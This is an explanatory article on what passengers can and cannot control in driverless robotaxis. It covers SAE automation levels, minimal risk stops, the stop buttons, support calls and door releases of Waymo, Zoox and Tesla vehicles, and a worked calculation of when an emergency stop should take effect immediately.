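# Passenger Control and Override in Driverless Transport

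## Who does what in a vehicle without a driver

Driverless transport moves people in cars, shuttles and trains without a human driver. Airport people movers have run without drivers on closed courses for decades. Robotaxis, self-driving cars that people hail with a phone app, are newer and run on public streets. By August 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was deploying cars to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. The International Energy Agency forecasts up to three million robotaxis by 2035, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

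A human taxi driver steers and brakes, agrees the route, pulls over when a passenger feels sick, calls an ambulance and talks to the police. In a driverless vehicle, software steers and brakes, remote staff handle some of the other tasks, and passengers handle the rest. The passengers have no training for these tasks and may well not be paying attention.

Most of the vocabulary for dividing up these jobs comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International and known in the industry as J3016. It defines terms and imposes no requirements. It deliberately avoids the word "control" because lawyers, engineers and the public each mean something different by it, and saying that a person "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority. Passengers do none of the driving,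 but they can still influence where the vehicle goes and whether it continues the trip.

### Systems, domains and levels

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is switched on. Driving here includes steering, braking, watching the road, reacting to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel, which SAE International leaves to the user even where software makes some of those choices. In a robotaxi fleet, however, the relevant user may be the company that dispatches the cars, so the definitions alone do not guarantee the passenger a choice of route.

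The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the makers designed the ADS, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The limits need not be technical, since a company may also set them based on revenue or risk. They restrict a passenger's choices because the ADS cannot drive to a new destination outside the domain.

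SAE's scale of automation runs from level 0 to level 5, and only levels 3 to 5 involve an automated driving system (ADS). At the lower levels a human drives, with or without help. The scale covers road vehicles, not those that run only on rails, though the same questions about who does what arise on a train.

At level 3 the ADS drives, and a fallback user may look away from the road but must be ready to take over. When the ADS meets something it cannot handle, it sounds an alert and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The fallback user must then take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The user must do the same after an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds.

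At level 4, if a part breaks or the vehicle is about to leave its operating domain, the automated driving system (ADS) stops the vehicle, and nobody on board has to do anything. A robotaxi that serves a fixed area of a city is a typical example.

A level 5 ADS is not limited to an operational design domain. It can drive wherever a typically skilled human could, although it would still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. The people on board are passengers, as at level 4.

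A fallback user and a passenger may sit in the same kind of seat and do the same thing, but only the fallback user neglects a duty by falling asleep. A level 4 system does not need a passenger to take over. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who was riding home one night in 2025 and next remembers Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK. A designer therefore cannot count on a passenger to notice a danger. The vehicle has to be safe with everyone on board asleep, and anything an alert passenger can do is an additional safeguard.

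A person's role can change during a trip. In a private car with a level 4 motorway feature, the owner drives to the motorway, becomes a passenger on it, and drives again afterwards. The car may prompt the owner to take over as the motorway ends, but the owner has no duty to do so, and the ADS stops the car if they don't. J3016 also allows for a level 3 vehicle whose fallback user sits in a remote office, in which case the people in the vehicle are all passengers.

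### One trip, from booking to exit

Suppose a woman books a robotaxi home. She picks the destination, and the fleet operator, the company that runs the cars, decides whether to accept the trip. According to SAE International, a fleet operator's jobs include checking that each vehicle is fit for service, switching on its automated driving system (ADS), and authorising the trip, including payment and route. Until she boards, the woman has a customer's authority to request a ride or cancel it.

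Once the car moves off, the automated driving system (ADS) has full authority over the driving. The passenger cannot steer or brake, and a vehicle built only for driverless use may have no steering wheel or pedals. She can still make whatever choices about the trip the operator's app or screen offers.

If unannounced roadworks block the lane and the ADS finds no way past, it can contact a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who supplies a path around the works. The ADS still does all the driving. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) describes guidance "without direct control of the vehicle", and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which covers guidance to the UN rules, makes the same distinction. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes over a wireless link and can overrule the ADS. A remote assistant cannot brake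 for a passenger who calls for help, though the passenger may assume otherwise. SAE's definitions also exclude answering customers and setting destinations from remote assistance, although the same person may do those jobs as well.

A police car then comes up behind with its lights on. The passenger cannot carry out the officer's instruction, so someone or something else must. Draft UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the ADS to be able to detect and respond to such instructions. They include orders to pull over, give way, stop after a collision or keep off a particular road, and may be given through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. A manufacturer may also use other means, such as remote help or letting the officer drive the car. The fleet operator answers to the police for the vehicle. These arrangements have failed in practice. Texas moved to require licences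 and emergency response plans for driverless fleets after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

Fire crews can also have authority over the cabin. The firefighters who woke Kasendar opened his door without waiting for him to do it.

At the end of the trip, the ADS selects a place and stops. The passenger then opens the door and decides when to step out. The place the ADS selects may be safe for a parked car but unusable for a passenger in a wheelchair.

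### How the vehicle comes to a stop

If the same passenger wants to stop early, she may have a button to press. The button sends a signal to the ADS instead of applying the brakes directly, as a pedal would. The ADS then usually stops the car using the same procedure it uses when something breaks.

In that procedure, the ADS performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing the vehicle to a stop in the safest place it can reach. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state in which the manoeuvre ends. The ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres by type and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. UN drafters have recently replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in parts of the UN rules, so readers will find both terms there.

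The end state varies. According to the UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next motorway exit or in the nearest parking spot. SAE International even allows for a return to the depot, which is not what a passenger who wants to get out is likely to want. The end state depends largely on what still works. In an example from Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a low-speed city shuttle might have to halt on the spot if its forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances ahead, is damaged.

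When a passenger asks to stop, the vehicle may be working normally, so the automated driving system can choose from the full range of stopping places, though a better place may take longer to reach. A carsick passenger will probably accept another minute's travel to a side street, but one who smells smoke will not.

The definition does not help with that choice because it covers only the risk of a crash, not smoke, a heart attack or a violent fellow passenger. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, addressed this gap in *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), suggesting that sensors in the cabin might detect a hazard there and trigger a stop in the vehicle's path. It also suggested warning passengers, by text or sound, that other vehicles could be passing close by.

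A vehicle can also reach a minimal risk condition without stopping somewhere safe. A writer for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous, and the UN drafting shows one reason why. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) makes clear that vehicles must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not they have a fallback user. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the UN text does not define an unsafe stopping place, and that manufacturers need not report a stop in one if the vehicle reached the required condition. An operator could therefore have a clean record of completed stops even if it had left passengers beside fast traffic.

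If a catastrophic fault, such as a total loss of power, disables the ADS, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop wherever it is. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from the minimal risk condition. A stop button that acts only through the ADS would not work after such a fault.

### Commands, requests and four kinds of power

At level 3, the ADS gives the fallback user control as soon as they request it, because they may feel a broken suspension part that the ADS does not monitor and must be able to act on it. Under J3016, an ADS at level 4 or 5 "may delay" a user's request to end automated driving, and it disengages only after the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver is driving.

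SAE International gives two examples of a car delaying the handover of control to a person. In a tight curve, the car may hand over gradually, as the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged in driving again. In a fast convoy with small gaps, the car may leave the convoy first, because a human might not be able to drive safely so close to the vehicle ahead. Both delays are reasonable, but J3016 sets no maximum for either.

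Both examples also assume that the vehicle has a steering wheel. Without one, a passenger can end automated driving only by having the vehicle stop. Under J3016, passengers may be able to demand a stop, for instance by pulling an emergency lever, and the ADS then either reaches a minimal risk condition or stops in its path. The permission to delay applies to ending automated driving and does not mention stops. That omission is weak grounds for any conclusion, because J3016 only describes systems and does not impose requirements.

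Designers need to distinguish between a command, which the vehicle must carry out, and a request, which it may delay, alter or refuse. An emergency stop is a command because the vehicle must stop, even if the ADS keeps some choice over the last few metres. A pull-over request lets the ADS choose both when and where to stop. Whether a control is a command or a request depends on how it is engineered, whatever its label suggests.

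Passengers' powers fall into four kinds, and each stands differently on this point.

| Power | What the passenger does | Command or request |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the trip | Gives a trip command: a new destination, an added stop, a gentler driving style | A request, despite the name. The operator or the ADS may refuse it, for example because the address lies outside the operating domain |
| Stopping | Makes a pull-over request or an emergency stop | The pull-over request may wait for a suitable place. The emergency stop is a command |
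| Calling for help | Opens an emergency call | A command as far as opening the line goes. What happens next depends on the person who answers |
| Getting out | Unlocks and opens a door | A command once the vehicle stands still. While it moves, the locks may hold |

Passengers have these powers only if they can work the controls. A blind rider cannot change the trip on a touchscreen without audio, and someone who cannot raise an arm cannot pull a lever on the ceiling.

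Controls that look like commands but work like requests cause a separate problem. If a passenger presses a red button and the car drives on for another two hundred metres, the passenger cannot tell whether the delay is deliberate or the button is broken, and may try to open the door.

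## What passengers can control on services running today

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, has a Stop button in the ceiling. Pressing it makes the car pull over once it finds a place at the side of the road. To stop the car in its lane, a passenger must pull the door lever all the way up. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) explains both controls, and few passengers would guess how either works without reading it.

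Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also publish instructions for passengers. The fullest account of Waymo's controls is the Passenger Safety Plan of January 2026, part of its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission approved the plan on 14 August 2026, along with a new vehicle, the Ojai, to run alongside the existing Jaguar I-PACE cars, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Zoox's *Rider Manual* is undated, and some of its details may be out of date. eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design* describes a refreshed vehicle, reported in June 2026, with a sharper passenger screen and better two-way audio near the doors.

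Tesla also runs robotaxis based on the Model Y, an ordinary production car. Its help pages for them are undated. Tesla's California service has a human driver, according to its *CA Rider Rules*, so the table omits it. The table covers only American services. Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run robotaxis in China with their own vehicles and apps, and the entries below do not show how those services work.

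| | Waymo (I-PACE and Ojai) | Zoox | Tesla Model Y | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the information | January 2026, unless the entry differs | Undated | Undated, unless the entry differs | 4 September 2026 |
| Starting the ride | Tap Start ride on the cabin screen or in the app | Fasten seat belts, then tap Start Ride on the cabin screen | Tap Start Ride in the app or on the cabin screen | Fasten seat belts, close the doors and trunk, then tap Start Ride on the cabin screen |
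| Asking for a stop | Tap Pull over on the screen or in the app | Tap Pull Over on the screen, or ask support staff | Tap Pull Over on the screen or in the app | Tap Pull Over on the screen or in the app, or press the ceiling Stop button. In imminent danger, pull the door lever fully up |
| What the vehicle then does | Confirms the request by sound and on screen, then looks for a safe spot. The passenger can cancel | Support staff confirm the request by voice. The vehicle then pulls over once conditions are safe | Stops at the nearest safe location. Support staff then make contact | Pulls over at the roadside for either button. Stops in its lane for the lever, but may pull over instead at high speed |
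| Reaching help | Support button on the screen; phone, chat or email through the app | Emergency Call Button in the ceiling; Help on the screen; phone or text; the app in some cities | Support button on the screen or in the app; phone | Support button on the screen; phone. The ceiling Stop button also opens a call |
| Opening the doors | Pull the handle twice (undated company statement, which names no model) | Tap the screen. After a pull-over request, support staff help to open the doors | Tesla's help pages give no special procedure | Tap the screen or lift the door lever gently |
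| Opening the doors without power | The plan gives no procedure | Pull an emergency handle by the window and push the door. Zoox does not mention power loss | Rear doors: pull a cord hidden in the door pocket (February 2026) | Pull the door lever fully up and push the door |
| Off limits | Driver's seat, steering wheel, pedals, gear shift, outside sensors (undated rules) | Testing the vehicle; getting out at an unexpected stop unless told to | Front-left seat; trying to take control with the wheel or pedals | Opening a door before the car has stopped, except in an emergency |

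### What happens after a request to stop

Pull Over is a pull-over request in all four columns of the table. Waymo gives the most detail on how the car chooses where to stop. Its system weighs parking law, the passenger's experience and the effect on traffic, using stored road maps and live data on free kerb space. Waymo uses the same approach for routine drop-offs and for reaching a minimal risk condition. According to an older, undated help page, the car may stop in the road if Waymo's system determines that is safest. None of the three companies' instructions gives a maximum time or distance for a pull-over.

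Waymo confirms by audio and on screen that the button has worked and that the car is looking for a spot, but it does not say how long the search will take. Passengers who press the button by accident can cancel the request. Zoox and Tesla describe no way to cancel.

When a Zoox passenger taps Pull Over, support staff speak through the cabin audio to confirm the request, and the vehicle "will then pull over at the earliest and safest opportunity". Read literally, this means the vehicle keeps driving until someone at Zoox has spoken to the passenger. That should prevent some false stops, but it delays the stop when the passenger really needs one. Zoox does not explain what happens if no one at the company answers, or if the passenger cannot hear the question or reply to it.

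The button above each row of seats in a Zoox opens an emergency call but does not itself stop the vehicle. The person who answers can send the vehicle a request to pull over, contact the emergency services, or both. Zoox cautions that the call may take a moment to connect.

Tesla describes the Cybercab's ceiling button inconsistently. In the cabin overview, Tesla reserves the button for emergencies and says it makes "an immediate pull over request", ends the ride and connects the passenger to support. In the chapter on emergencies, Tesla lists it with the on-screen Pull Over button as a way to end a ride when the situation is *not* immediately dangerous. Lower on the same page, Tesla warns passengers to use "these methods" only in immediate danger. A carsick passenger cannot tell from this whether they may press the button. Tesla also does not explain whether the ceiling button makes the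 car brake harder, or stop in a worse place, than the on-screen button does.

The Cybercab's door lever is the only control in these instructions that amounts to an emergency stop. Pulling it mechanically releases the door, and when the door opens, the car ends the trip and stops in its lane "as soon as safely possible". The passenger therefore has to open a door in a moving car to get the fastest stop available. On a highway, the car may instead treat the pull as a request and head for the roadside. That may well be safer, but Tesla does not publish the speed at which the behaviour changes, so the passenger cannot know in advance which response they will get.

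### The button that Tesla's safety monitors had

When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, an employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat. Electrek reported that monitors had buttons to stop the car or have it pull over. Passengers in the back had an 8-inch screen with Pull Over and Support buttons, while the monitor's main screen also had Stop in Lane, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla’s New Camera Cleaning Feature and the Future of Cleaning Robotaxis*. The phone app divided the controls the same way, as Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features* showed. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* mentioned both stop buttons without explaining who could use which.

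On Tesla's supervised rides, the monitor could make an emergency stop, but passengers could only ask the car to pull over. Tesla began offering rides without monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Tesla North's *Don't Touch the Wheel* (2026). Notebookcheck reported that Tesla at first mixed these with supervised rides.

Passengers in a Model Y may not have the monitor's Stop in Lane button. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* lists Pull Over and Support but not Stop in Lane. Tesla's main help page, *Robotaxi*, says passengers can ask the car "to pull over or stop", and its app listing uses almost the same words. Neither explains whether "stop" is a separate function. If it is not, removing the monitors also removed the only on-board control for stopping in the lane. The Model Y is designed to stop in its lane automatically when it detects a collision. If it keeps moving after a collision,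 Tesla tells passengers to tap Pull Over, which relies on the system to find a safe place to stop when its judgement is most in doubt.

Passengers in Tesla's Cybercab can stop the car in its lane by using the door lever. The button marked Stop has a different function.

### Screens, phones and ceiling buttons

Waymo's January 2026 plan describes no physical button for stopping the car or calling support. Passengers make both requests on a screen, and the location of the stop control on that screen varies. Waymo's *In-car features*, an undated help page, puts Pull over in the cabin preferences menu, with temperature and legroom. Another undated copy of the page shows it as a button directly on the passenger screen. The plan lists it among the screen's main actions, next to Start Trip and Call Rider Support. In July 2026 Waymo announced a redesigned interface for the Ojai, along with a voice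 assistant, so the button may have moved again. A frightened passenger could easily miss the stop control if it is inside a preferences menu.

A ceiling button's position does not depend on software, and the button may also help when the screen fails. Zoox tells passengers to press the overhead button if they cannot see any door controls on the screen, which suggests that the company expects the button to work without the screen. Zoox spreads controls around the cabin more than any other service, with a touchscreen beside each of the four seats and a call button over each row. The Cybercab's two passengers share one touchscreen and one Stop button.

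App controls have a different weakness, because only the person who booked has the ride in their app. Waymo stresses in its plan that everyone in the car, including the account holder's guests, can call support from the cabin screen. A Cybercab passenger can stop the ride from the cabin, but Tesla's instructions for changing the destination mention only the app, so someone whose phone has died may be unable to redirect the trip. Waymo passengers can change the drop-off on the screen or in the app, even after the car has arrived. If the car has stopped beside a hedge or a puddle, for example, the Pull ahead button moves it to the next eligible spot, which the passenger can view before accepting.

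How well a call substitutes for a stop button depends on how quickly someone answers. Waymo typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels half a mile. Zoox and Tesla give no response time in their instructions. Waymo has added an on-screen prompt that lets passengers request urgent support, but the plan gives no figure for how much faster staff respond to it.

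### Doors

A Waymo spokesperson, disputing a passenger's account of being unable to leave, told The Daily Dot that passengers can always pause a ride and get out by pulling the door handle once to unlock the door and again to open it. A passenger who pulls only once could reasonably conclude that the door is locked. The statement does not name a vehicle, and the double pull may not apply to the Ojai, which has what Waymo (2026) calls "elevator-like doors". The Passenger Safety Plan covers unlocking both models from outside, but it does not explain how to open an Ojai door from inside or how to open either vehicle without power. Waymo has separate protocols for police and fire crews on each model, but a passenger is unlikely to have read them.

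Zoox passengers use the emergency handle only after trying the door button on the screen and calling support, and only if support staff tell them to get out at once or nobody can be reached. The two handles are in diagonally opposite corners of the cabin, so two of the four passengers have to reach or move across to use one. Unlike Tesla, Zoox does not say what the vehicle does if someone pulls a handle while it is moving.

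The manual release for the rear doors of a Model Y is a cord in the door pocket. In newer cars, the passenger pulls a red button to remove a cover, pulls the cord upwards and pushes the door, according to Safe Ride News' *Mechanical Alternatives to Electronic Door Buttons* (2026). A rubber mat may hide the cover. Only some cars from model years 2020 to 2024 have this release in the rear. A robotaxi passenger may be in a Tesla for the first time and, unlike an owner, have had no chance to learn where the release is. Tesla's help page on collisions and emergencies does not mention the cord.

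The Cybercab is simpler in this respect, because the same lever opens the door with or without power, but its effect depends on how hard the passenger pulls and whether the car is moving. A light pull opens the door of a parked car and does nothing during a ride. A full pull works the mechanical release in either case. Using the release without power may shatter a fully closed window, so Tesla advises passengers to turn their heads away. The doors swing outwards and upwards, and Tesla warns that they may be heavy and that passengers should hold the door up while climbing out. A person with weak arms may be unable to manage the firm pull and heavy lift.

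The companies also differ on whether passengers may leave a car that has stopped unexpectedly, and Waymo's wording leaves them the most authority. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator in January that it instructs passengers to stay seated with belts fastened, but that they "can exercise their judgment to leave". Zoox tells passengers not to get out unless staff or an audio message directs them to, except in an emergency when they cannot reach support. Tesla instructs Model Y passengers to stay inside unless told otherwise, but after a collision to get out and move to a safe area if they can.

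### The steering wheel and other forbidden controls

Waymo's I-PACE and Tesla's Model Y still have a steering wheel and pedals within reach of the front seats. Both companies ban passengers from sitting in the driver's seat or touching the driving controls. In its rules, Waymo also bans touching the windscreen wipers and the buttons on the centre console, and says it monitors important controls. In its plan, Waymo says the car comes to a safe stop when somebody tampers with the outside sensors, but does not say what the car does if a passenger turns the wheel.

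Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* don't cover that either, but there is some evidence from rides. A former Tesla engineer filmed himself tugging the wheel on one of the first unsupervised trips. Tesla North reported that the wheel gave him no control over the car and that the screen displayed an instruction not to touch it. Notebookcheck added that a Model Y will pull over if someone nudges the wheel too many times. If that is right, nudging the wheel is a crude way to make the car pull over, though Tesla forbids it. Zoox may also end a ride if a passenger stays unbuckled, and a Cybercab may pull over if it detects a belt worn wrongly.

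The Cybercab has no steering wheel, but its touchscreen has a small joystick for moving the car manually. Tesla intends the joystick for first responders, who must call support and show a badge before using it, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. Two passengers who found the joystick on their screens could not move the car with it.

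Zoox bans "unauthorized testing" of any aspect of its vehicle or service. Tesla forbids equipment meant to record or measure how its robotaxis work, and it may suspend passengers who post footage of themselves breaking the rules. These bans protect the companies' secrets and keep people from interfering with traffic for fun. They also discourage a nervous passenger from trying the stop button on a quiet street to see what it does, so that passenger may well press it for the first time in an emergency.

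## Deciding which powers passengers should have

Zoox put a call button in the ceiling, Waymo put a pull-over request on a screen, and Tesla made the Cybercab's door lever stop the car in its lane. The companies had no agreed rule for choosing among these designs. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, acknowledged in its *Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (AVSC, 2020) that there was "no industry consensus on the proper balance" between passengers' agency and the risk of surprises in traffic.

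AVSC recommended that every fleet-managed vehicle at level 4 or 5 have at least an emergency stop or an emergency call. A year earlier, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium had asked for an emergency stop in every commercial robotaxi, "reasonably accessible and always available". A designer has to decide early whether to include a stop because the rest of the service depends on that choice. If the vehicle offers only a call, the operator needs enough staff to answer at once. An emergency stop needs software that can choose a stopping place within seconds.

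### Five levels of power

The most limited power a passenger can have is an emergency call. A mistaken call takes a few minutes of a staff member's time and puts nobody in traffic at risk. The person who answers may also have better options than stopping. Under the definition that AVSC (2020) published with its guidance, fleet staff can reroute the vehicle as well as pull it over, so they could send a passenger with chest pains to a hospital.

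The drawback of having passengers call for help is that nothing happens until someone answers and understands the problem. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 passengers and took 22 rides in three Chinese cities. On one ride, Deng noticed that the car was moving abnormally slowly, panicked and wanted to get out. Deng could see no emergency button but eventually found a phone icon on the screen. After Deng explained the situation to customer service, a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car. The delay did little harm because the car was moving so slowly. But the call needed a phone connection, a free member of staff and a passenger able to describe what was wrong, which someone sitting next to an attacker may not be able to do.

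With a pull-over request, the passenger does not have to wait for a human, and the ADS, whose sensors cover the traffic behind, chooses where to stop. *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars* (Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass, 2020) described a similar division of labour, in which the user asks for a manoeuvre, such as stopping at the next car park, and the car carries it out. This works well for a passenger who has spotted a friend on the pavement. But the request has no deadline, and on a motorway the next suitable place may be several minutes away.

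An emergency stop is for a passenger who can't wait for help or for the vehicle to reach a parking space. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium was thinking of fire in the cabin, violence between passengers, and outside events such as a bridge collapse or an earthquake. In the first two cases, the ADS may be driving perfectly and have no sensor that detects the problem.

A passenger who leans on a stop button by accident can leave the car standing in a live lane, perhaps at night. The Consortium treated any use outside an emergency as misuse or abuse and wanted designers to discourage it, for example with a control that needs two separate movements. Such a control reduces false stops, but it can also keep a passenger with weak hands from stopping the car when they need to.

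Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues for letting people pause an automated system. A system has intervenability if people can temporarily change what it is doing and it then continues by itself. In one of Herrmann's examples, a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of preschoolers passes. People tend to avoid emergency stops because they are disruptive and restarting is slow. A passenger who could pause a ride and resume it with one tap would have less reason to hesitate. Pausing would also be useful for everyday errands. One of Deng and He's interviewees wanted to stop for a bottle of water or to collect a friend, which he could have asked a human driver to do but could not do in the robotaxis he had used.

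Pausing in a traffic lane is as dangerous as an emergency stop, and pausing at the kerb is a pull-over request with a Resume button. The power to restart is new, but it adds a danger because one passenger may tap Resume while another is getting out. Herrmann's evidence is also thin. The chapter concerns AI at work and derives its categories from theory, and Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind to test.

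A steering wheel and pedals give a passenger the most power. They might be the passenger's only way to avoid a danger if the ADS drove towards it and ignored every request. One chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, a 2015 book on automated driving, notes that every autonomous vehicle its writers knew of had a "big red button" that returned control to the driver, which implied that the human had final authority. The chapter also raises the question of whether it is ethical for the vehicle to hand control back.

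Passengers usually cannot be relied on to take over driving in an emergency. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how even the professional crew of Air France Flight 447 failed to recover in 2009 after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misread the situation, and the plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. People are bad at taking over in an emergency at the last minute, and Elish reports that Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this handoff problem. A robotaxi passenger may have no licence, be drunk or not have looked at the road for ten minutes. If the safety of the ride depended on that person taking the wheel, they would be a fallback user, and the operator could not offer the ride to a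 blind person, a child or anyone who wanted to sleep.

### When stopping helps and when it harms

Which of these powers is useful depends on the danger. The table covers the Consortium's examples and adds illness, threats from outside and errors by the ADS.

| Hazard | Who notices first | Who can act | Does stopping help or harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin fire | Passengers, by smell or heat. If they are asleep, only a smoke sensor | The ADS can stop, passengers can get out, and staff can send a fire crew | Helps, because nobody can safely leave a moving car. In a fast lane, passengers may step out into traffic |
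| Violence between riders | The victim. Staff, if they are watching or listening | Staff can speak to the cabin and send police. The victim may be unable to reach a control | Helps if the victim can get away. Harms if it leaves them with the attacker on an empty road |
| Threat from outside | Usually the passengers. The ADS may register only a pedestrian in the way | The ADS can drive on if the road is clear. Staff can reroute it and call police | Usually harms, because a moving car is harder to attack |
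| Illness | The sick person or a companion. If a lone rider has collapsed, possibly nobody | Staff can call an ambulance or redirect the car to a hospital. A companion can give first aid | Helps with nausea. With a heart attack, it may delay treatment unless an ambulance can reach the stopping place quickly |
| Flood or collapse ahead | An alert passenger, the ADS, or staff who have heard a warning | The ADS can stop or turn back | Helps before the car reaches the danger. Harms if it stops in the water or on the bridge |
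| Driving error by the ADS | An alert passenger or another road user | The passenger can demand a stop. Staff can intervene if they learn of it in time | Helps if the car is speeding or on the wrong side of the road. Harms if it halts the car on a level crossing |

Every row of the table includes a case where stopping makes the danger worse. The clearest is the threat from outside, where a passenger whose car is surrounded by hostile people needs it to leave. Of the five powers, only the call and driving the car personally might achieve this. Waymo told Jalopnik that threatened passengers can contact 911 or support staff, change the destination, or ask the car to pull over. If the only emergency control in a cabin is a stop, a frightened passenger may use it simply because it is there. A designer can reduce that risk by labelling the control "Stop the car" instead of "Emergency".

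An emergency stop does not help when a car has already stopped by mistake. One of Deng and He's interviewees was in a robotaxi that turned on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road because of a windblown bag. On another ride, his car met a second robotaxi at a turn, and the two stood facing each other for ten or twenty minutes. Passengers therefore also need a way to call someone who can get the car moving again.

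Passengers also misread good driving. An ADS may brake for a cyclist nobody in the back seat has seen, and a nervous passenger may mistake the braking for a fault. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give a button press when the ADS has detected nothing wrong.

### How often must a press be justified?

A simple calculation shows when it pays to stop at once. Let *p* be the chance that a press is justified, *B* the harm that a justified stop saves, and *C* the harm that a false stop causes. On average, stopping at once saves *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It pays when

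*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a justified stop prevents 20 units of harm and a false stop on a slow street causes 1. The car should then stop at once if the chance that a press is justified exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. It should therefore stop even if 19 out of 20 presses are mistakes. On a motorway, where a false stop might cause 10 units of harm, the threshold is 10/30, or about 33%. The same press can justify an immediate stop on a side street but not on a motorway.

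An operator could replace the invented figures with data of the following kinds.

| Quantity | Invented figure | Data that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, the chance that a press is justified | None; the operator compares the real rate with the threshold | A review of every press, using cabin recordings and passengers' accounts, with separate rates for streets and motorways |
| *B*, the harm that a justified stop saves | 20 | Injuries by length of delay in fires, assaults and medical emergencies in taxis and buses |
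| *C*, the harm that a false stop causes | 1 on a slow street, 10 on a motorway | How often other vehicles hit a car standing in a lane, by speed, lighting and traffic; injuries from hard braking and from passengers getting out |
| Missed stops | Absent from the formula | Interviews with passengers who wanted to stop but did not press, and reviews of incidents in which nobody pressed |

*B* has to be a net figure, because a car that stops for a real fire blocks the lane and creates the same traffic danger as one that stops for a dropped handbag. If the 20 units on the motorway were the saving before subtracting 10 units of traffic danger, the net saving would be 10 and the threshold would rise to 50%.

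The threshold also depends on how soon the car could reach a refuge. If a hard shoulder is 15 seconds away, stopping in the lane prevents only the harm that the fire or the attacker would do in those 15 seconds, say 4 units. The motorway threshold is then 10/14, or 71%, and the car should nearly always head for the shoulder. If the next refuge is five minutes away, stopping in the lane prevents much more harm and the threshold falls again. An emergency stop should therefore use a refuge if the car can reach one within a few seconds, and otherwise stop in the lane.

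Cabin sensors can help determine whether a passenger's press of the button is justified. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of motorway presses are justified, which is below the 33% threshold. A sensor raises an alarm in 80% of the justified cases and in 5% of the false ones. If a press coincides with an alarm, the chance that it is justified rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, and the car should stop. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 2%, too low to justify stopping even on a slow street, but software should rely on that figure only for dangers the sensor can detect. A smoke detector cannot detect a knife, so software that treated the lack of an alarm as evidence against every danger would overrule the passengers who most need the button.

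The formula counts only presses, so it leaves out passengers who cannot find or reach the control. Such a control may have an excellent record because it produces few false stops and its many missed stops go unrecorded. The formula also adds up harms that fall on different people. The passenger benefits from the stop, while the motorcyclist behind bears much of the risk and had no say in it. A designer who gives the motorcyclist's injuries extra weight for that reason will set a higher threshold.

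### Power without a duty to use it

In WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Edward Straub, AVSC's executive director, used the industry's favourite comparison, the lift. He wrote that someone in a lift does not control it and is not responsible for supervising it, but can still stop it or ask for help. The comparison holds for responsibility, since nobody expects people in a lift to monitor it just because it has a stop button.

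The comparison with lifts is weaker on safety. A lift runs in its own shaft, so an unnecessary stop mostly annoys the people inside, whereas a car that stops on a motorway endangers other road users. The comparison supports giving passengers a stop control without requiring them to monitor the driving, but it does not show that the car should stop immediately at 70 mph.

In a web interview that AVSC (2020) quoted, Straub also said that the guidance was about giving passengers "a sense of agency" and some recourse in an emergency. These aims are different, because a button connected to nothing could give passengers a sense of agency but no recourse in an emergency.

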